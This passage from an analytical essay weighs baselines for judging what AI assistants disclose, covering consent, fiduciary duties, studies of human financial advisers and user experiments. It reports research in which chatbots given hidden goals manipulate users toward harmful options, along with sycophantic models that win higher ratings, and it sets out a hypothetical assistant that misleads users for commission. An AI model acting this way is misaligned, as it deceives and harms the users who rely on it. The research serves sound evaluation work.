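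Gradual change makes consent easier in one way. Villiger points out that people in ordinary psychotherapy or a new relationship can reconsider at each stage and stop, which they can't do in a single psychedelic session. Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends approaching big decisions in small, reversible steps, such as living together before marriage. An assistant could do this by offering the wine lessons one at a time. But by the time the user approves the tenth lesson, the first nine have already changed their tastes. The user can therefore consent to every lesson without ever agreeing to the overall change.

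### Approval afterwards

A developer might set these difficulties aside and ask users later whether they are glad they had the information. Supporters of nudges propose a similar test, that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds this test ambiguous and distinguishes several kinds of case. Some people already have clear preferences, and a nudge helps them satisfy these, as honest advice does for the insurance user. Others have a problem with self-control, as Diana may. The test is hard to apply when people would be content with the results of either of two nudges, or when the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they judge it.

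The wine drinker is a case of the last kind. The user will approve of an explanation by the new tastes it gives them, and would approve of silence by their old tastes if they understood the choice. A survey could find 100% satisfaction with either policy. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, since people might be happy either way. They add that looking directly at welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the outcomes are comparable.

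Approval is also easy to get for anyone who can change the person who gives it. Bob will praise the conspiracy theories once he believes them. Jacobs, using an example from Paul, remarks that even if no vampire regretted becoming one, somebody couldn't decide on that basis whether to become a vampire.

Later approval is more informative when an evaluator also asks the people who got the other disclosure policy. If users who heard about an exclusion are glad they did, and users who did not hear about it wish they had, both groups favour disclosure and the choice of baseline no longer matters. The evaluator must first tell the second group what the assistant left out. Otherwise many of them will be satisfied only because they don't know about it. The evaluator must also allow for luck, because a patient who suffers an undisclosed complication will regret the silence more than one who recovers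 well.

Later approval, even if unanimous, can't fully replace consent, because an assistant needs permission at the time it acts. Approval may show that the information was good for people, and a user may forgive an assistant for volunteering it. But if an assistant tells someone how a relative died after they asked not to know, it acts without their permission, even if they are later grateful.

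## The trusted adviser: duties, and evidence on human advisers

Consent can't supply every baseline, because somebody first has to explain to users what they are agreeing to. The law of professional advice avoids this problem by giving clients certain rights as soon as the relationship begins, so they don't have to bargain for honest advice. Lawyers, doctors and many investment advisers are fiduciaries, which means they use their judgement on behalf of people who depend on them and can't easily check their work. The trusted-adviser standard compares what an AI assistant discloses with what such an adviser would have said.

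### From legal duties to a standard for what to say

A fiduciary's main duties are loyalty, care and telling clients what they need to know, including any conflict of interest. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes how these duties work in the US law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of that law, agents must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know or should know, if they know the client would want those facts or the facts are material to their duties. In a dispute about whether an agent disclosed enough, the agent has to prove that they did.

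This rule settles several questions that the other baselines leave open. An adviser must disclose what the particular client would want to know, a test similar to the one the UK Supreme Court set for patients, and so doesn't have to disclose every fact. The rule applies even if the client doesn't ask, and the words "should know" also cover a seller who avoids finding out whether a product suits anyone.

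Loyalty requires advisers to keep their own interests out of the advice. Under the Restatement, agents may not profit from deals they make for the client, help the other side, compete with the client or use the client's confidential information for their own purposes. Kolt points out that these rules also spare clients from having to write instructions that anticipate every way an agent could take advantage of them.

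An adviser also has to explain the facts in terms the client understands. In the insurance example, a loyal adviser would say, without being asked, something like "this policy doesn't suit you, because it excludes your heart condition, and I would earn a commission if you bought it".

An adviser who knew for certain whether the insurance suited the user would bring W, the user's average payoff, to 1.0. Human advisers rarely know that much. Suppose a good one is right 90% of the time, so W is 0.9. The seller's sales-maximizing policy gives the user 0.7, which is the same as silence but 0.2 less than the adviser. An assistant that is right 95% of the time beats the adviser by 0.05 but remains 0.05 below full disclosure. The human adviser therefore sets a standard between silence and full disclosure.

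### Why an assistant might owe a user this much

Many users would never have consulted an adviser. For them, the causal baseline is a web search or a guess, and an assistant could do better than either and still give poor advice. The trusted-adviser standard is an entitlement baseline, so its defenders have to show why users are entitled to it.

Lange (2026) argues for this in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. Some people become fiduciaries by taking on a recognized role, such as trustee. In Lange's account, a relationship can also make someone a fiduciary if they undertake, openly or by implication, to act in the other person's interest and that person reasonably relies on the undertaking. He argues that a developer gives such an undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned for the user. Terms of service that deny the undertaking don't necessarily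 cancel it, because the law often treats such undertakings as binding whatever the contract says.

The strength of the undertaking depends on what the developer built the assistant for, how much personal information it invites users to share, and how long they are meant to keep using it. Lange thinks all three strengthen the undertaking once a user has relied on a general-purpose assistant for months and given it custom instructions. They may not for a tool meant to answer a single question. The insurance assistant would probably owe more to a user who has discussed their health with it all year than to a visitor who asks one question on a comparison website.

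Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way conversational assistants imitate people. He argues that developers who make software behave like an adviser take on an adviser's responsibilities. At present, he says, an assistant could favour an advertiser over a user without the user knowing. He also answers the objection that software is a tool, like a hammer, and that nobody expects loyalty from a tool. He replies that a hammer doesn't guide people through every part of their lives, and that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant.

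Both arguments place the duty on the developer, who decides how the assistant behaves across millions of conversations. It is therefore more natural to compare an adviser with the assistant's whole disclosure policy than with a single answer. Erickson accepts that fiduciaries make honest mistakes, so one wrong recommendation doesn't prove a breach.

Lange also mentions a rival explanation of where the duties come from. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel see fiduciary duties as the terms the two sides would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. This makes the standard a kind of imaginary consent, which is as weak as real consent when the seller has no competitors. Lange holds that the duties go beyond whatever the parties actually agreed to, but doesn't settle the dispute.

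### Four duties and the comparisons they imply

Lange lists four duties: loyalty, care, candour and good faith. They don't all use the same baseline.

| Duty | What it requires of the insurance assistant | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The commission plays no part in the advice | None, since a conflicted judgement is already a breach |
| Care | It checks whether the insurance suits the user, if it reasonably can | Full disclosure, including what it could have found out |
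| Candour | It tells the user the result and mentions the commission | Full disclosure of material facts |
| Good faith | The developer doesn't change how it advises for reasons that users never accepted | What the user agreed to |

Loyalty is the most unusual of the four duties because an adviser can breach it without causing a loss. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds. An assistant paid by commission that gives advice worth 0.9 could likewise violate the duty, even though its users do as well as the human adviser's clients. Comparing users' welfare can't detect this, so an evaluator has to examine how the developer trained the assistant and what the developer rewards.

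A developer who trains an assistant on signals of real benefit to users is doing what loyalty requires, and has no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for those signals. Lange treats reliance on them as mainly a problem of competence, but it becomes a problem of loyalty if the developer learns that the ratings are misleading and doesn't fix them because doing so would reduce engagement. The clearest conflict comes from rewarding an assistant for keeping users or making money from them.

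Lange says a developer must eliminate such a conflict if possible. If not, the developer must neutralize it, for example by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that designs the assistant's behaviour. If that fails, the developer must stop the activity. Erickson gives more weight to disclosure. He suggests that an assistant should mention a conflict whenever a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised, perhaps at the top of its message. For example, an assistant whose developer takes money from payday lenders would say so when a user asks about small-business loans. It might refuse to answer if the conflict were bad enough.

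Lange's order of priorities works better for a rational insurance user, because a notice about the commission changes nothing. Replacing the commission with a flat fee removes the reason to recommend unsuitable insurance, so W can rise to 1.0. Finding out how real people respond to such notices takes experiments.

Care includes a duty to investigate. According to Lange, a developer who could detect a pattern of harm among users but doesn't look for it breaches this duty, even if the harm wasn't preventable. So if the insurance assistant could easily and conclusively check whether the policy suits the user, the baseline is 1.0, even if it never checked.

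The duty of candour lasts as long as the relationship. Lange cites research on an AI companion whose developer changed its behaviour in an update without telling users. Afterwards, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose roughly fivefold. A silent change can also harm users who have learned to trust an assistant's advice. If the insurance assistant has been right 90% of the time and its developer switches it to recommending the insurance to everyone, users who still trust it will always buy, and W falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Lange also considers a general warning at sign-up insufficient. Users told that an assistant tends to flatter them will forget the warning or assume that it doesn't apply to the current conversation.

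The duty of good faith restricts even developers who mean well. Lange imagines a developer who makes an assistant push back on requests more often, believing this is better for users. The developer has no commercial conflict, since it expects to lose business from the change, and it has hidden nothing, since it announces the change. But some users had set up the assistant to work differently, and Lange argues that imposing the change on them exceeds the developer's authority, even if the developer is right about their welfare. The trusted adviser baseline therefore differs from user-optimal disclosure, under which the change would be acceptable if it improved results. Lange would still allow changes that the law requires or that protect other people.

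Erickson's view is closer to user-optimal disclosure, since he wants assistants to consider users' overall health and well-being. He tries to limit the resulting paternalism by describing the assistant as an adviser rather than a moral authority. Such an assistant could tell an adult about vaping and mention the risks, but would refuse to advise on self-harm. He doesn't say exactly where the boundary lies, but suggests weighing how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it affects anyone else.

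### An adviser whose client may change

When information changes what a user wants, as in the wine example, loyalty doesn't settle which tastes the adviser should serve. Fiduciary duties still help, because they regulate how the adviser handles that choice. According to Kolt, agents must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. An adviser could tell the wine drinker, "I can explain this, but you may stop enjoying what you drink now", and let them decide. The warning discloses a material fact. It doesn't give the user a way to compare the two sets of tastes, but it lets them know they have a choice, which neither silence nor an unprompted explanation would do.

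Loyalty also distinguishes advisers who give the same explanation for different reasons. Lange worries that developers who maximize engagement will push users towards preferences that the assistant can satisfy more easily. An assistant that earns a commission on fine wine has a conflict of interest when it explains what makes fine wine good, whereas an assistant with nothing to sell does not. We can see this difference without deciding which tastes are better. But the absence of a conflict doesn't show that the user is better off for having learned about fine wine.

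### Doubts about fiduciary software

Kolt, who thinks agency law is useful for AI, also explains why it is hard to apply. The duty to disclose depends on what an agent knows or should know, but researchers can't yet reliably determine what an AI system "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. An evaluator testing disclosure can partly avoid this problem by giving the same model the user's details in a setting where it has nothing to sell, and asking directly whether the insurance suits them. If the model correctly says no there but recommends the insurance during a sale, the evaluator can treat it as having known, for the purpose of the test, that the insurance was unsuitable. The test would miss a model that conceals the answer in both settings.

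Another doubt is whether software can be disloyal at all. Kolt points out that AI systems can already deceive people and withhold information strategically. He therefore considers it outdated to compare software agents, as legal scholars once did, to typewriters and calculators, which have no interests to put ahead of their owner's. He adds that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is growing but still limited. The more ordinary worry is that an agent with no interests of its own can still serve someone other than the user, because profit-seeking companies build these agents.

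Kolt's most serious point is that turning loyalty into instructions for an AI agent is, in a sense, the AI alignment problem itself, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. So telling a developer to build a loyal adviser doesn't tell them how to do it. This matters less when we use the adviser as a baseline, because an evaluator doesn't need to know how to train a better system to recognize that its advice falls short of what a good adviser would have said, just as a lawyer can prove that a surgeon was negligent without knowing how to perform surgery.

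Enforcement is harder. The usual remedies for disloyal agents are better incentives, monitoring and lawsuits, but Kolt doubts these will work well for systems that make decisions at great speed and scale that nobody can interpret. He discusses a presumption of disloyalty that the agent would have to rebut by explaining and justifying its conduct. In the insurance example, this would move the burden of proof from the user, who can't see the disclosure policy, to the developer, who can.

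Some critics reject the fiduciary approach for technology companies in general. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital service providers as "information fiduciaries", with duties towards the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in 2019. Lange summarizes the main objections as structural conflict, the difficulty of enforcement at scale, and the risk that the fiduciary label will crowd out stronger measures. An example of structural conflict is a company that makes money by holding users' attention, which might find it hard to put users first without giving up its business.

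Lange replies that his proposal is narrower. It covers assistants that people use over long periods, not digital platforms in general. It requires changes inside companies, such as independent reviews and records of why they made decisions, and he offers it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

Lange's reply to the charge of structural conflict is the weakest part of his argument. He says that financial advisers' commissions are separate from their advice, while in commercial assistants the engagement metric is closely tied to what the developer trains the system to do. He concedes that the two are hard to separate with current methods. By his own rule, a developer who can't neutralize the conflict must stop the activity, which would be drastic for a large part of the industry. He also warns that developers might adopt a few internal procedures and claim to have met the duties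 while the conflict remains.

These objections matter most to lawmakers. Evaluators can compare an assistant with a loyal adviser even if no court calls its developer a fiduciary. But the comparison is useful only if evaluators know what advisers say, and studies of real advisers give reason for caution.

### How real advisers behave

In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained auditors visited financial advisers and presented different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that are profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds with high recent returns, which leads to more trading. Others ran against the advisers' interests, such as a portfolio of index funds with very low fees. A loyal and competent adviser would have corrected the mistakes and left the good portfolios alone.

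The advisers failed to correct their clients' biases, and they often reinforced the ones that earned them money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. A real client who had such a portfolio and followed the advice would probably have done better with no advice. The study measured recommendations rather than investment results, because the auditors weren't investing their own savings.

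Advisers might give bad advice because of commissions, or because they believe it themselves. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested the second explanation by looking at what advisers did with their own money. They obtained records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who had personal portfolios at the same firm. These advisers had to deal with clients fairly, honestly and in good faith, and to recommend suitable investments, but Canadian law didn't make them fiduciaries.

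The advisers invested much as their clients did. They traded often, chased returns and bought expensive funds, with average annual fees of 2.43% in their own portfolios and 2.36% in their clients'. After fees and adjusting for risk, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than passive benchmarks. That is about 700 Canadian dollars a year on the median client's account of 23,500 dollars.

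Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers kept the same habits after leaving the industry, when they had nobody to persuade. This suggests they hadn't held these funds merely to persuade clients to buy them. The average adviser would even have earned more by copying their clients' portfolios. The researchers also studied clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died or retired. This confirmed that advisers influenced how their clients invested, and didn't simply attract people who already agreed with them.

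These results undermine a popular test of advice, which is to ask the adviser "what would you do in my position?" Many of the Canadian advisers could have answered truthfully and still given costly advice, because they apparently knew no better than their clients. The test works better in other professions. The same researchers cite studies of professionals who did know better than the people they served, in which estate agents kept their own homes on the market longer than their clients' and sold them for more, and pharmacists and chefs were less likely than other shoppers to pay extra for national brands.

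Linnainmaa and colleagues accept that conflicts of interest may still do harm. Some advisers may respond to them, advisers in other countries may behave differently, and firms could deliberately hire people who sincerely believe in expensive products. They don't think this last possibility explains their own sample of independent advisers, but it resembles a risk with AI. A developer could train an assistant on the writings of enthusiastic salespeople. The assistant would then recommend their products even without a commission, so removing commissions wouldn't improve its advice.

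### What a legal duty changes

Studies of annuities, which are retirement products with complicated fees, suggest that making advisers fiduciaries helps. It would achieve little if misguided beliefs were the whole problem.

US states differ in whether their common law imposes a fiduciary duty on certain advisers. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses these differences to study sales of deferred annuities. According to Investment Executive, a trade publication that covered an earlier version, the data included every transaction in one large firm's products from 2008 to 2015. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or $250 a year on a $100,000 investment.

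The duty also reduced entry by affected firms by 16%. Bhattacharya and colleagues modelled two possible causes, higher fixed costs for every adviser and higher costs for giving bad advice, and found that both mattered. In their simulations, making the duty stricter continued to improve the quality of advice.

Fewer firms could mean that some people get no advice. Suppose a duty makes insurance advisers right 90% of the time instead of 80%, but some clients lose their adviser and have to rely on their own beliefs, which are right 70% of the time. Since the gain and the loss are both 10 percentage points, clients are better off on average as long as fewer than half lose their adviser. The number of clients needn't fall as much as the number of firms, and in an earlier draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues found no decrease in the volume of annuities sold.

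*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied variable annuities, whose value depends on underlying investments. Insurers paid brokers commissions from zero to over 10% of the customer's investment, and paid more for selling worse products. Sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

The US Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary rule for retirement accounts in April 2015 and published the final version a year later, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. From the first quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2016, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, while sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion. Brokers and insurers seem to have responded before they had to. A federal appeals court struck the rule down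 in 2018.

A fall in sales over one year could have other causes, but Egan and colleagues also found that buyers became more sensitive to expenses and that insurers offered relatively more cheap products. Under conservative assumptions, they estimate that investors benefited.

Loyalty and competence therefore both matter, and a duty aimed at one doesn't guarantee the other. The gain of 0.25 percentage points is about a twelfth of the 3 points by which the Canadian clients trailed passive benchmarks. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different products in different countries, but it suggests that advisers can become more loyal and still leave clients well short of what good advice would give them.

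### The average adviser or an ideal one

"What a trusted adviser would have said" can mean what advisers usually say or what they ought to say. The insurance example shows how much this difference matters. The table compares three disclosure policies with four possible advisers. The first adviser sincerely believes the insurance is good for everyone and, like the Canadian investors, this adviser's clients follow the advice.

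| Adviser used as the baseline | Client's payoff | Sales-maximizing policy (0.70) | Assistant right 80% of the time | Assistant right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, recommends it to everyone | 0.30 | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.65 |
| Right 75% of the time | 0.75 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Loyal and certain of the answer | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

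The sales-maximizing policy looks like a great improvement on the misguided adviser, even though it still sells unsuitable insurance.

Average practice is still a useful baseline for a government that wants to know whether switching from human advisers to an assistant would make people better or worse off. But it can't establish what users deserve, because a whole profession can fall short. Variation within a profession makes the average even less informative. Clients of the Canadian advisers whose own portfolios performed worst earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of those whose portfolios performed best.

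Fiduciary duties describe what a competent and loyal person would do, whether or not most advisers do it. An evaluator can approximate this standard by choosing advisers with good records, paying them a flat fee, giving them time to investigate and asking what they would tell the user. This panel sets a higher standard than typical advisers meet, but it consists of real people, unlike the fully informed self that philosophers imagine. Its answers would also show where good advisers disagree. In those cases, an assistant should probably present the disagreement instead of choosing a side.

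### When the assistant knows more than any adviser

A panel of people becomes a weak standard once the assistant knows more than they do. Suppose the assistant can always tell whether the insurance suits the user, while the best human adviser is right 90% of the time. A seller whose assistant only has to match the adviser can have it recommend the insurance to every user it suits and to one in seven of those it doesn't. The assistant's advice is still right for 90% of users, so it passes the test. But it sells to 40% of users instead of the 30% who would buy under full disclosure, so the seller has used the assistant's better information to make a third more sales.

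The pattern of mistakes would identify this seller. Three in ten of the human adviser's mistakes consist of talking users out of insurance that suits them, while all of the assistant's mistakes lead to a sale. An evaluator who knows which users the insurance suits should therefore check the direction of the mistakes as well as the average payoff.

The other solution is to imagine a loyal adviser who has the assistant's knowledge. The Restatement supports this reading, since its duty to disclose covers what the particular agent knows or should know, not what the profession knows. For the insurance user, the baseline then rises to 1.0, the same as full disclosure. For users who make mistakes or have little time, such an adviser would choose what to say and how to say it, so the standard comes close to user-optimal disclosure. The two still differ, because loyalty forbids a conflicted judgement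 even when it does no harm, and good faith forbids improvements that users never authorized.

Under this reading, two assistants with the same results can get different verdicts. One tells users everything material and is right 95% of the time because it could not find out more. The other knows the answer in every case and misleads 5% of users to earn a commission. Both have a W of 0.95 and beat the best human adviser, but only the first has behaved as a loyal adviser would.

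Holding assistants to their own knowledge could discourage developers from improving them, since a better-informed assistant would have to disclose more. The duty of care reduces this problem by covering what the assistant could reasonably have found out, but someone must decide what is reasonable. Lange suggests leaving this to outside reviewers who have no commercial ties to the developer and have access to its data and cost estimates. Without such access, an evaluator may not be able to tell what a superhuman adviser would have known. The human panel is then the best baseline available, and it works better as a minimum than as a target.

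## Experiments with users and tests of models

Experimenters can estimate what would have happened without an assistant's disclosure by giving the disclosure to some people and comparing them with a control group. Whatever the control group receives instead is the baseline. If researchers tested the sales-maximizing insurance assistant on rational users, they would find no average effect compared with a control group that got no advice, a loss of 0.15 compared with one that asked the friend, and a loss of 0.3 compared with one that got full disclosure. All three experiments could be well designed. A reader who saw only the headline "assistant doesn't harm users" would have to look up the control group to know what it meant.

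### A neutral assistant as the control

Researchers often compare a badly behaved assistant with a well-behaved one. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison with 233 people, who each made three hypothetical decisions. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to cope with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the buyer's needs and budget, and one with a low initial price and an expensive subscription. Participants rated each option on a 10-point scale, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

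All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to give unbiased help for the user's benefit. The manipulative one had a secret target among the harmful options, like an assistant whose developer earns a commission on one product. The manipulative assistant scored 100 points for steering the user to the target, 50 for steering them to another harmful option, and none if the user chose the good option. A third assistant had the same incentives plus a list of psychological tactics.

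Participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of purchase decisions and 42.3% of emotional ones after talking to the manipulative assistant, compared with 28.3% and 12.8% after talking to the neutral one. These figures include switches from one harmful option to another, and the paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases. The list of tactics made almost no difference, which suggests that a hidden goal was enough to produce the effect.

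Participants' ratings before the conversation provide a second baseline, which is close to silence. The table shows how the average rating of the good option changed:

| Type of decision | Neutral assistant | Manipulative assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | +1.00 | −0.60 | −1.60 |
| Emotional problems | +1.03 | −0.17 | −1.20 |

The manipulative assistant did substantial harm in both purchases and emotional decisions compared with the neutral assistant. It hardly lowered the good option's rating in emotional decisions compared with participants' own earlier ratings, so most of the gap between the two assistants in those decisions is help that participants didn't get. But the manipulative assistant also raised the rating of the option it was secretly promoting, by about 1.5 points in purchases and 1.4 in emotional decisions, so it looks harmful against either baseline.

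After talking to the neutral assistant, participants had the good option among their top choices in only about 48% of purchase decisions. Someone who fully understood the options would have chosen the good one every time, so full disclosure would have been a much stricter control.

We also can't tell why participants switched to a harmful product in 28.3% of cases after neutral advice. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the model may have had its own biases, but people may also change their minds when asked the same question twice. A group that rated the options twice without talking to anyone would have separated these explanations.

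Asking participants for their opinion would have missed most of the problem. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of those who had the manipulative assistant found it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them. Among those who had the neutral assistant, 97.5% found it helpful.

### One-sided cards as the control

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with a control group that never talked to an assistant. It reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The paper defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this definition, manipulation wrongs a person even if it has no effect, so the researchers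 measured the process and the results separately.

The study measured the process by counting how often the model's messages contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It measured the results by checking whether people changed their beliefs and whether they then acted on those new beliefs. It calls the second measure persuasive efficacy because people may also have responded to honest arguments.

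About a third of the participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro with instructions to pursue a hidden goal by using manipulative cues. Another third talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and with an instruction not to deceive. The rest turned over cards with information on them. Each participant considered one of three subjects:

- Public policy: whether to support a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. Participants could sign a petition or give up part of their bonus for a donation.
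- Finance: how to divide a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. Participants could ask to see a financial adviser or invest a real bonus.
- Health: which of two fictitious food supplements to prefer. Participants could ask to see a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial.

Results differed by domain:

| Domain | Strengthened an existing belief | Reversed a belief | Agreed to a further step | Committed money |
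|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both versions of the model beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards, most of all with instructions to manipulate | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | Both beat the cards |
| Health | The version without such instructions did worse than the cards | The version with such instructions did best | No significant difference | No significant difference |

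The cards were biased. In the finance experiments, for instance, participants saw three favourable cards about one fund and three unfavourable cards about the other. The control group therefore received some information, but not full disclosure. The experiments show whether a chatbot persuades people more than a biased leaflet would. If both change the same number of minds, the chatbot's measured effect is zero.

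Using the cards as the baseline makes the differences between domains hard to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues report that the cards were unusually effective in the health experiments, where they were presented as reviews from focus groups, and that this may partly explain the chatbot's weak results there. Suppose the chatbot changed the minds of 40% of participants in both health and finance, while the cards changed 35% in health and 20% in finance. Compared with the cards, the chatbot would add 5 percentage points in health and 20 in finance. Compared with people who read nothing and kept their views, it would add 40 in both. The comparison between the two versions of the model is safer, since both were compared with the same cards within each domain.

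In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative cue when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was only given a hidden goal. Participants changed their beliefs at about the same rate in both cases. An evaluator who counted only cues would therefore judge the version told to manipulate much worse, but one who measured only belief change would find little difference.

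Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change anyone's mind. The model may have resorted to these appeals when a person was already resisting, so the result doesn't show that they work badly. To test whether they do, researchers would have to decide at random which conversations contain them.

These results don't show whether participants made worse decisions. The funds and supplements each had advantages and drawbacks, and the policies were matters of opinion, so the researchers had no right answer to compare with. They measured beliefs and choices but not W, the user's average payoff in the insurance example. Researchers also can't ethically cause participants serious harm deliberately to see whether an assistant is capable of it.

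### What people would otherwise have done

For claims about what chatbots do to society, the relevant control is what people would otherwise have been doing. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that researchers and journalists often forget this. His main example is a *Science* study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

In several of that study's experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize. The study reported that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and concluded that sycophancy was "both prevalent and harmful".

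Tappin objects to both comparisons. In one experiment, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to regard the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The humans in the 49% figure were mostly anonymous strangers on Reddit or advice columnists. Somebody who has quarrelled with a colleague is more likely to talk to a spouse or a friend, who may take their side at least as readily as a chatbot would. Tappin argues only that we can't tell from the study whether friends are more sycophantic than chatbots.

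The objection doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to choose between two versions of a chatbot. But no developer would release a chatbot that condemns every user, so even for this purpose the experiment needs a third version that gives a fair opinion. Without it, we can't tell how much of the difference between the other two comes from flattery and how much from condemnation.

A friend's opinion may also be too low a baseline. If a loyal adviser would have told the user that they were partly at fault, a chatbot that leaves this out falls short of the trusted-adviser standard, even if every friend would have left it out too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, found evidence of such an omission. The sycophantic model's answers were significantly less likely to mention the other person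 in the conflict or to consider their point of view. Participants nevertheless rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again, so a developer who chose between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the sycophantic one.

The same pattern appears well beyond sycophancy. These are some of the comparisons Tappin collects, including persuasion studies on which he was sometimes an author:

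| Use of a chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to GPT-3 for 15 minutes to reduce loneliness | Watching YouTube, or sitting alone with one's thoughts | Chatbot better |
| | Talking to an anonymous stranger online | About the same |
| Learning about crime rates and vaccine safety | No research | Chatbot better |
| | Searching the internet | No detectable difference |
| Learning about science | Text written by experts | Mixed |
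| Changing political opinions | No message | Large effect |
| | A written message | Smaller effect |
| | A video advertisement | Mixed |

Several of these studies used models that are now years old, so the direction of some results may have changed. The table still shows why an effect should be reported with its control group. Being assigned to a control group can also harm participants. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, the control group received no treatment and knew they were on a waiting list. Being on a waiting list may make symptoms worse, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit.

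### Showing information only when it helps

Real people can do worse with more information, so an assistant might do best by showing it only in some cases. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, work out when it should. A person has to classify a case x, such as an email that may be fraudulent, and an assistant can show them extra information, such as a machine-learning model's prediction. Let r₀(x) be the chance that the person makes a mistake without the information and r₁(x) the chance with it. The value of the information in that case is

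V(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

V(x) is negative when the information makes a mistake more likely. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that if the assistant may show the information in at most a share B of cases, the best policy is to rank the cases by V(x) and show it in the top share B, leaving out any case where V(x) is negative. If there is no penalty for providing information and B is 100%, the assistant should show whatever is expected to help.

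Nobody can observe V(x) directly, because a person who has seen the prediction can't then decide as though they hadn't. The researchers therefore use data in which different people judged the same case with and without help. For an email, they estimate the chance of a mistake as

P(fraud) × P(person misses it) + P(legitimate) × P(person wrongly flags it)

An invented example shows why it helps to separate the two kinds of mistake. Suppose that people working alone miss 40% of fraudulent emails and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones, but that people who see the prediction miss 10% and wrongly flag 30%. If an email has a 50% chance of being fraudulent, seeing the prediction reduces the chance of a mistake from 25% to 20%, so the assistant should show it. If the chance of fraud is 20%, seeing the prediction raises the chance of a mistake from 16% to 26%, so the assistant should withhold it.

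A policy based on estimates can do worse than silence, but only by a limited amount. Let ε be the error in the estimate of V, λ the lowest estimated value at which the policy shows the information, and b the share of cases in which it does so. The increase in mistakes compared with silence is the average of −V over the cases it shows, counting the others as zero. Since the true value is the estimate minus the error, and the estimate is at least λ in every case shown, this gives

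increase in mistakes ≤ √b × ‖ε‖ − λb

where ‖ε‖ is the typical size of the error (its root mean square). If the policy shows information in a quarter of cases, the typical error is 0.1 and λ is 0, it can cause at most 5 extra mistakes per 100 decisions.

Giacchetta and colleagues tested the policy on records of human decisions about 1,000 emails and 1,200 blurry images. For the images, the information was a short list of likely labels.

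| Task | Silence | Full disclosure | Best selective policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% correct | 76% | 81%, with B at 30% |
| Images | 77% correct | 85% | 86%, with B at 90% |

In the email task, silence beat full disclosure, which can't happen with rational users. "Full disclosure" here means always showing the model's prediction, which can be wrong, so it is a lower standard than telling people the truth. The selective policy's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers tested on a fifth of the data, about 200 emails and 240 images, and the last column gives the best result from nine values of B. At higher values of B, the policy did slightly worse than silence on the emails.

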